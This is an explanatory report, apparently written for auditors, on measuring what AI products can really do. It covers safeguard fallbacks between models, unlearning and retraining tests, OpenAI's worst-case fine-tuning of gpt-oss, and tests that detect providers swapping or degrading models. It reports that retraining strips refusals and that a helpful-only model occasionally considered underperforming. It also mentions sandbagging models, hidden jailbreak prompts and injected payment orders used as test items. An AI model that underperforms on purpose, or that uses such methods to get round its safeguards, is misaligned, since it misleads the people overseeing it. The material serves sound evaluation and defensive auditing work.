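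The gap was much wider on a test built around Firefox. Each model received a set of known crashes and had to turn one into an exploit that could run the attacker's code. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials (221 of 250), and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so neither figure is a success rate against a browser in normal use.

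Anthropic did not report cybersecurity scores for Fable in the system card. It reasoned that the classifiers consistently trigger on these tests and pass the work to Opus 4.8, so Fable's performance must be nearly identical to that model's. For its launch announcement, Anthropic ran Fable with flagged requests blocked instead of passed on, and Fable made no progress. The cloud storage company Box, in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, reads the chart of these results as a score of 0.0 on every test.

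| How the tester reaches the weights | Working exploits on the Firefox test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked, the API default | 0% | Launch chart, as Box reads it |
| Fable 5 with fallback, as in the apps | About 9% | Inferred from Opus 4.8's score |
| Mythos 5 with safeguards off | 88.4% | Measured |

The middle figure could be too low or too high. On ExploitBench, the stronger model had worked for an average of 27 turns before the safeguards activated, and Opus 4.8 might benefit from that work. But Opus 4.8 also has cybersecurity safeguards in normal use, so app users might get less from it than Anthropic's testers did.

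An outside tester with access only to Fable would conclude that the model writes exploits poorly or not at all. That would be a fair description of the product, whose safeguards outside testing found strong but not perfect. But it would underestimate what the weights can do by a factor of about ten, and no number of further runs would correct the error.

How much capability a fallback hides depends on the gap between the two models on the task, which varies a great deal even within one field. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of them and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%, so someone who tested Fable only on CyberGym could easily conclude that its safeguards hid very little.

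### Where the two products match

Outside the flagged subjects, Fable's test results are a good guide to Mythos's capabilities. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer, Mythos and Fable both scored 85.0%. A tester who concluded from Fable's cybersecurity results that it was a copy of Opus 4.8 would underestimate its software-repair score by about 11 points.

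Terminal-Bench 2.1 lies in between. Some of its command-line tasks triggered the classifiers even though they are not attacks. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%.

A rough check is to weight each model's score by its share of the trials:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

Fable's actual score was 2.6 points lower. Chance may account for some of that. Opus 4.8 may also be unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or a model may do worse when it takes over a job that another has half finished. An auditor shouldn't assume that a system with a fallback will score the weighted average of its two models.

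She also has to decide what to do with flagged runs. Counting them as failures understates what Fable can do, and counting them as successes credits Fable with another model's work. Dropping them skews the sample if the classifiers tend to flag harder tasks. The best she can do is record them separately, much as she would a run that hit its token limit, and report how many there were.

Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News points out that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. It is also an average over all customers. Box notes that security teams are not typical users, and the same caution applies to anyone whose ordinary work touches a flagged subject. Anthropic said at launch that Fable would, for the time being, use the fallback for most requests related to biology and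 chemistry, which could affect an insurer that reads medical reports all day.

Frequent fallbacks can make customers believe that a supplier has replaced the model. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and when it returned in July, many users thought it had become less intelligent. According to the developer and blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an outside benchmarking firm found the cause in a day. The weights were the same, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A news digest, AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, reports a drop of about 10 points since June on one outside benchmark, though a digest is weak evidence for the exact number. A company that had approved Fable 5 in June because of that benchmark would have been running a noticeably weaker system under the same name a month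 later.

### A limit that users could not see

At launch, Anthropic used a different kind of safeguard to stop other companies using Fable to build competing frontier models, partly because it feared speeding up developers who might take fewer precautions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's statement, since removed, that this original safeguard would "limit effectiveness" by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. The safeguard did not block the request or pass it to Opus 4.8, and the user would not be told about it. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

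Within 48 hours, after a furious reaction, Anthropic announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests. It apologised and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrow, but users can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it, so a visible one has to be broader and will catch more innocent requests. Anthropic warned that the switch would cause more false alarms while it improved the classifiers.

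Mowshowitz thinks the tradeoff was worthwhile. He argues that a visible downgrade in 0.3% of cases does less harm than a secret one in 0.03%, because secrecy leads every user who gets an odd answer about machine learning to wonder whether it was sabotage. He also has some sympathy for Anthropic, since every developer trains its models to hold back in ways that users can't see.

That comparison has some merit, but the two kinds of limit affect an audit differently. A limit trained into the weights is present whenever anyone tests that version. Anthropic's safeguard switched on or off at runtime, depending on the request. The same product could therefore perform at full capability on an auditor's test of general programming but below it on her company's own project, and nothing in the log would distinguish the two.

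The usual remedies can all fail here. An auditor can set refusals aside, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, but can't do the same with deliberately weakened answers, because they look like genuine attempts. Transcripts may show only ordinary mistakes, as they did with Cedar, the model that imitated a smaller one. Changing the scaffold or raising the effort doesn't remove a limit the supplier imposes on its side. A technique for detecting a swapped model from outside might find nothing, since the underlying model is the right one. The symptoms can also mislead. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which an outsider would probably have blamed on an unstable model.

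The low average understates how often the limit affected the customers it was aimed at. If the affected 0.1% of organisations each sent an average share of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have met the limit. AI developers probably send much more traffic than that, but even at ten times the average, the share would have been 3%, a hundred times the published rate. In an audit of language-model development, the limit could have affected nearly every test.

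Anthropic had at least disclosed the safeguard, though deep in a system card of more than 300 pages. Because of that disclosure, a careful reader could have doubted only the low scores on one subject rather than every low score. The episode is a reason to keep dated copies of a supplier's documents. Anthropic corrected the card on 11 June, and the current edition mentions the old safeguard only in its list of changes and in a short passage on the model's welfare. Someone who tested Fable in that first week and looked up the safeguards in July would have found a description of a system with different safeguards.

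### New versions and more tiers

Fable's safeguards kept changing over the following months, sometimes without a new version of the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing, mainly on everyday tasks such as interpreting laboratory results. The insurer's summaries of injury claims might have improved overnight, and the handlers would naturally have thought they had a better model.

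Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again with identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these versions, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of the Firefox trials. Flagged requests to Fable 5.1 still went to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, although Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in July and that model scored 52.4% on the same test. Anyone who repeated June's exploit tests on Fable would therefore have reported no progress.

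A tester checking whether the model could find flaws would have made the opposite mistake, taking a change in safeguards for a new skill. Fable 5.1 allows customers to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had restricted, though it still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic's own test on open-source software showed no improvement in the skill itself. Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5.

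Fable 5.1's safeguards also trigger fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though more than Opus 5's. But paddo found that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench in Anthropic's own table, and a footnote attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards. He adds that in Anthropic's attack tests of the new version, every successful attack got through while the fallback model, Opus 4.8, was answering. If so, a company that approves Fable also needs to test Opus 4.8, because that model will answer some of the company's requests.

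The arrangement still applied to the versions Anthropic released in November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos, mostly in biology and cybersecurity. Access to Mythos has become wider. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing useful work in security or biomedical research to apply for it through two verification programmes.

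There have been more than two sets of safeguards in practice. In June, Anthropic planned to give some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity ones left on. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. A firm could therefore have Mythos checking its code while Opus 4.8 answers its programmers' security questions in the chat app. To capture such differences, an inventory needs to record which safeguards apply to each product as well as the model's name.

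A model's place in the cheaper Opus line also no longer indicates a lower ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports that the model matches or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the document. Opus 5.5 also comes with safeguards, so its public behaviour understates its capability in the same way.

Developers draw these lines in different places, which distorts comparisons between their models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic's classifiers had triggered in 42% of cases on the FrontierBench benchmark and that the figure fell to 5% with Opus 5. OpenAI's classifiers never triggered there for its model Sol. A company using that benchmark to choose between the two suppliers would partly have been comparing their safeguards. That may be what it wants if it will use the products as sold and its work resembles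 the benchmark, but fewer interruptions don't show that a supplier's model is more capable.

### How far to trust the supplier's comparison

Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which chose what to test and which version to report. Its summary table for the June models has scores for both products on only four tests, all in programming or computer use. In biology, where the fallback was broadest, the table has results only for Mythos. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its model is very capable and that its safeguards work, and a wide gap between Mythos and Fable supports both claims.

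Some outside evidence supports the upper end of the gap. The AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found it about as good at cybersecurity as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and ahead of GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model it had tested. The institute also examined Fable's safeguards but did not publish scores for the two products on the same tasks, so Anthropic is the only source for the tenfold difference on the Firefox test.

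Even Mythos with its safeguards off doesn't show the capability ceiling. Mythos is still trained to refuse harmful requests, and on a standard set of them it responded harmlessly about 97% of the time, the same as Fable. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for some of its biology tests but did not directly compare it with the finished model, and that version occasionally considered underperforming. The institute expected Mythos 5 would have done better with more tokens. The 88.4% is therefore a lower bound, and the gap between Fable's behaviour and the true ceiling may be larger than the published one.

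Anthropic warns that its safeguards-off scores may not be comparable with public leaderboards, where models usually run as customers get them. A buyer who compares Mythos's system card score with a rival's leaderboard score is comparing what one company's weights can do with how another company's product performs. Fable's score is the right one for deciding which assistant to deploy, provided the test set contains the buyer's own kind of work. The insurer could run 200 of its injury and pollution claims through the API and count how many come back blocked or with Opus 4.8 named in the response. That count would be a better guide to its own exposure than the 5% average, and it could repeat the test whenever Anthropic announces a change.

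## Retraining tests of whether a restriction removed an ability

When Anthropic switches off a classifier, the full ability of the model behind it is immediately available again. Developers also build restrictions into the weights, which can't be switched off this way. They can do this by training the model to refuse, by *unlearning* (further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model), or by *data filtering* (removing texts on a subject from the training data before training starts). In all three cases, someone who asks about the subject gets nothing useful and can't tell whether the ability is gone or only unexpressed.

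*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) tests whether a restriction removed an ability, using tiny networks that report which features an input contains. The researchers trained the networks to stop reporting one feature. In some networks, restoring the old value of a bias, a constant added to the output, was enough to bring detection back, so the rest of the network must still have carried the information.

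A large model has no such constant to look up, so testers train it a little further instead. If the ability is still in the weights, training only has to undo the suppression, and a few examples may be enough. One example was enough for the models deliberately trained to underperform. A few examples can add only a few facts to a model that lacks the ability.

The number of training steps a model needs to regain its old score has to be compared with the number needed by a similar model that never had the ability and gets the same training. A model that recovers after 500 steps has relearned quickly if the comparison model needs 50,000, but not if it needs 600. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of this baseline the main problem with measuring relearning time.

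### Facts that came back

Deeb and Roger avoided teaching the model the test answers during retraining by testing it on different facts. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Then they retrained the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. A correct answer to one of those 157 questions therefore had to come from knowledge left in the weights after unlearning, or from luck.

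For knowledge from the original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. As a check, Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for fictional people and retrained a model that had never seen them. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

When the researchers first taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. Guessing produces a rate of at least 25%, so those methods may have removed nearly everything. Recently added facts seem easier to erase than facts from the original training. If a vendor shows the insurer that it can delete a customer's details from a model it tuned last month, that is little evidence that it could delete older information.

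This design works for facts but not for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into parts that don't help with one another. It can also miss facts that are hidden separately in different places in the model.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared unlearning with ordinary refusal training on the same small model, Zephyr-7B. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and counted the answer the model rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge.

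| Restriction | Score before retraining | After 5 examples on the subject | After 10 examples from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| Unlearning (NPO) | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Retraining on ten examples from outside the subject can't have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions about it. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the subject comes up, was among the best unlearning methods at the time, but retraining reversed it more completely than it reversed refusal training.

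*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure between the new training text and the erased text matters more for recovery than a shared topic. A tester who picks examples only by subject could therefore miss a recoverable ability. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret came back within one to three training steps on the secret itself, but not after 50 steps on background text from the same field. A failed attempt to recover an ability with one kind of text is thus weak evidence that the ability is gone.

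*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that unlearning should be judged against a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. That model would also lose any useful skill that depended on those data. A method designed to keep such a skill is therefore suppression, even if it is useful. A supplier that advertises unlearning with no loss of related abilities is probably describing suppression.

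### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and, for comparison, others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

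The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best restrictions added after training. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly eroded circuit breaking, a safeguard the researchers had added to a finished model for comparison.

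When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to work with them. In a deployed system, a search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter took out. Circuit breaking stopped models from using such passages, but no defence withstood retraining combined with a passage.

The models were weak for their time, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of laboratory skill. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question.

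Two later studies used medicine as a harmless stand-in and suggest that filtering is less secure, at least when it removes whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much medical text each then had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model that had undergone unlearning needed 13 times fewer tokens than one trained without individual medical words and phrases, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained without whole medical documents.

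In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report that their document-filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up after 0.10 million tokens of retraining. They also interrupted the original training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. That model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

A hundred thousand tokens is roughly the length of a novel, which is probably too little text to teach a model medicine. The model more likely learned how medical articles are written, which alone makes their text easier to predict. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts instead, so both results can be right. The 20-fold advantage also depends on the endpoint. When Glarou and Jaggi trained for longer and tested medical questions, their model ended up level with one trained without individual medical words. These results don't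 overturn *Deep Ignorance*, but "resists retraining" means little without a stated measure of recovery.

### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

A fair objection to all these tests is that the model may have learned the ability during the test. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

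Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference. They record the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example. The loss, in bits, shows how badly the model predicted the right answer. They add these up and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

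excess description length = (sum of losses before each update) − n × (final loss on new examples)

If five training examples take 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits to encode, and the finished model averages 1 bit on new ones, then the model took 8 − 5 = 3 bits of generally useful information from the training. When a model already has the ability, this total is small and each further example adds less. When it has to learn something new, the amount per example may rise at first, as the model starts to combine what it has learned from earlier examples.

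Donoway and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. Shuffling the answers at random brought it close to zero, as it should, because there was nothing general to learn. Teaching a model multiplication beforehand cut the information it needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching a new ability to that of revealing an existing one. *Bits That Count* finds the same gap of orders of magnitude across several model families. However, the measure depends on the training method and so far covers only training on worked examples.

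*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that changing just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit parameters hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short email, so by this rough argument most of the recovered skill must have been in the model already.

An auditor doesn't need the theory to answer the objection, but she does need controls.

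| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Hold back questions whose answers don't follow from the training examples | Whether the examples gave away the answers |
| Give the same training to a model that never had the ability | Whether the training can teach it |
| Give the same training to the model without the restriction | How much comes from practice with the format |
| Repeat the training with shuffled answers | Whether any training at all raises the score |

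The most convincing control, and the hardest to get, is a matching model that was never trained on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, but hardly any commercial model has such a counterpart. Most audits will have to rely mainly on questions held back from the retraining data.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Whether retraining reveals an ability or teaches it doesn't matter when the question is what an attacker could do with the weights, since the attacker can use the ability either way. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier releases had mostly reported how often the published version refused, which shows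 little about what a determined person could turn it into.

The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 computer security puzzles.

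Biology scores rose substantially. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every time, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the missing refusals and the browser rather than to new knowledge of biology.

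The training had little effect on cybersecurity performance. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version completed a simulated network attack without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed because it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and stopped too early.

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It generally scored higher than the open-weight models, though on most tests one of them came close to gpt-oss as released. The researchers didn't retrain the open-weight models, so the comparison overstates how much gpt-oss improved on them.

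OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how this testing informed the release. OpenAI asked whether attackers could train the model to reach the company's "High" danger level, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that comparable open models mostly existed already. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish.

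OpenAI's retraining test gives a much better upper bound on the model's ability than a refusal rate does, because few attackers could match OpenAI's own training methods. The bound may still be too low, since the training sets were small and the scaffolds simple, and the researchers concede that further training on biology texts might have added more. OpenAI had cut some biology datasets roughly in half before the original training, with no visible effect on the model's scores, so this light filtering offers little reassurance. The bound will also become outdated, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level.

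### What ordinary tuning does

Most companies that retrain a model want it to write better reports, but they can accidentally weaken its restrictions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) distinguish such accidents from deliberate attacks. They tested deliberate attacks on 21 open-weight models. In every case, at least one attack raised the model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while it lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. They also observe that developers often test safety only on the original model.

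The evidence on how tuning accidentally changes a model's safety comes largely from medicine. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 33% to 38% of the time on three safety tests after the model was tuned on harmless medical exam questions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original, and that the drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models had become safer than its originals while three others had become less safe. Nobody can reliably predict whether tuning will make a model more or less safe, so the tuned model needs its own test.

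Suppose the insurer had hidden an order to pay in 200 test letters and the assistant obeyed none of them. By the zero-success formula, the true rate of obedience is probably below 1.5%. If the insurer then tunes the model on 5,000 of its handlers' summaries, that bound applies only to the old version. The insurer should send the same 200 letters to both versions, along with some requests that the old version refused and some harmless ones that it answered. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes this kind of before-and-after check in a checklist for anyone who modifies an open model.

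What else the insurer can do depends on who holds the weights. If it hosts an open model itself, it can run a small version of the retraining tests. It should also assume that any employee or intruder who can copy the weights can remove the refusals.

If the insurer buys tuning as a service, the provider keeps the weights, screens the training data and can repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues cite attacks in which harmful training data got past this screening. The insurer can compare the model before and after tuning, but the provider is unlikely to let the insurer train it for worst-case behaviour. The contract should specify who tests the tuned model, because the provider's published safety results are for the untuned one.

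An insurer that only prompts a closed model can't cause this drift through its own work, and nobody outside the developer can run a retraining test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods, prompting a helpful-only version of the model and training a copy on the specific task. The insurer can ask whether the supplier used either one, on which version of the model, and with what controls. If the supplier doesn't answer, the insurer should assume that the weights can do more than the product shows.

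## Tests of which model and settings a service is running

If the insurer asks its supplier for test results, it will receive results for a named model, but the service answering the handlers' requests may not match what was tested. The provider may have moved the service to a new version, changed a default, or stored the weights at lower numerical precision. It may send some requests to a cheaper model without saying so. It may also limit the context to, say, 128,000 tokens, which is too short for the insurer's whole 200,000-token claim file. The service may also develop a fault. In all these cases the assistant can get worse while the named model, properly run, remains as capable as before.

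### Faults that a provider has described

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped that summer.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for a context of a million tokens | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting put stray Thai or Chinese characters, or syntax errors, into answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not given |
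| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September (12 September for Opus 3) | Not given |

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low rate per request can affect that many users because each sends many messages. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay there and get a run of poor answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. The rate also varied by cloud service, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

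Users reported the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Their reports in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

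The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 also came to light through complaints. The lower default effort lasted 34 days, and the bug that discarded earlier reasoning lasted 15. Anthropic doesn't say what share of users either one affected. An unrelated change to the display had hidden the reasoning bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. According to InfoQ (2026), one customer, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files from her own logs and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms largely match.

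Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. But a customer who sees only the answers can't tell a fault from deliberate cost-cutting, and has no reason to assume that providers who publish less have fewer faults.

### Comparing two sets of answers

One odd answer is weak evidence that a service is running a different model or settings, because the same model can answer a prompt in different ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers from the service with many from a reference version of the model. It tests whether both sets come from the same probability distribution, meaning that for any prompt, each possible answer is as likely from the service as from the reference.

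In their main simulations, the auditor takes 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage to continue, and collects an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then computes a distance:

distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

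Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sides ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether chance could explain a distance of 6, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are 6 or more, she rejects the hypothesis that both sides ran the same model.

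With false alarms held at 5%, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the differences the researchers had introduced, such as lower precision or a watermark (its *power*). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, with false alarms held at 1%, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test, though according to the paper no provider knew of the work before its release.

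The insurer's supplier doesn't publish its weights, but the insurer can use the service's past answers as a reference. It could save ten answers to each of 25 prompts on the day it approves the assistant, then collect a new set each month. Comparing the sets would reveal a change since approval, but not whether the service was running the advertised model on the first day.

### One answer ranked against a hundred

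Sending the same prompt ten times does not look like ordinary use, so a dishonest provider could spot it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer from the service to each of 100 prompts taken from real conversations. The auditor also runs her own authentic copy of the model and collects 100 answers to each prompt from it.

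She scores every answer by how far down the authentic model's list of likely next tokens its words tend to lie. She then works out what fraction of the 100 reference answers score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If the service runs the same model, this fraction, r, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the n fractions are spread once she has sorted them:

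ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Four fractions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.02, because they are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because they are all high, which means the service's words are consistently less likely than the authentic model's own.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on models at reduced precision. The table shows each test's power, averaged over every possible share of traffic going to the reduced-precision version, from none to all. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a useless test would have a power of about 0.05.

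| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, distance test | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Neither test can reliably detect 8-bit weights with this much data. Both did far better at detecting a hidden jailbreak prompt, with the rank test scoring at least 0.86. The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial differences. One provider left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place and made the distance test reject every time. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%. The rank test's main drawback is that the auditor must have the weights, so it can't be used on the insurer's closed model.

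### Questions that give a model away

The simplest fingerprinting test is to ask the service what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models usually name their family and developer, but give a reliable answer to direct questions about size or precision less than 5% of the time. Telling another model in its system prompt that it was Llama often changed its answer.

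Better fingerprints use questions that models answer differently without being told to. The auditor first collects answers from each candidate model. She then tests whether the service's answers most resemble those of the model the provider claims to be running, using a distance measure or a classifier's output as the statistic. LLMmap uses a few specially written queries, and KBF uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods in 18 settings at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. LLMmap stayed within that rate in 11 settings and KBF in 12.

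Fingerprinting works best at detecting crude substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used LLMmap on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. According to a summary in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), about 45.8% of the endpoints failed, and one sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *Real Money, Fake Models* also applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers, with broadly similar results, but warns that passing it does not certify faithful service. An insurer that buys from a major cloud provider is much less likely to get a substituted model than one whose software vendor uses an unusually cheap reseller.

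### Where tests of the output fail

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat these methods. They trained classifiers on thousands of answers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, and accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time.

The distance test could not detect an 8-bit version when the provider sent it 20% of requests. The test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Ordinary benchmarks did not reliably distinguish the versions either. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits, and on a harder science test the 8-bit version scored higher. A provider could also recognise a published benchmark and send only those questions to the real model, so the insurer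 should test with its own unpublished files.

The benchmark scores also suggest that some of these misses are harmless. If the model does the insurer's work equally well with 8-bit weights, the insurer loses little beyond the price difference when a test fails to detect them. But a model can get worse at a particular task without its general benchmark score showing it, and nobody has compared how well the two versions find contradictions in claim files.

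Token probabilities are a stronger signal than text because a small change in the weights shifts them directly. The auditor again needs an authentic copy for comparison, and in March 2025 Anthropic's API did not return these probabilities. Even the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove which software and weights they are running. This protection lowered throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The provider has to offer it, though, so the insurer can help by asking for it in the contract.

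### When only part of the traffic goes elsewhere

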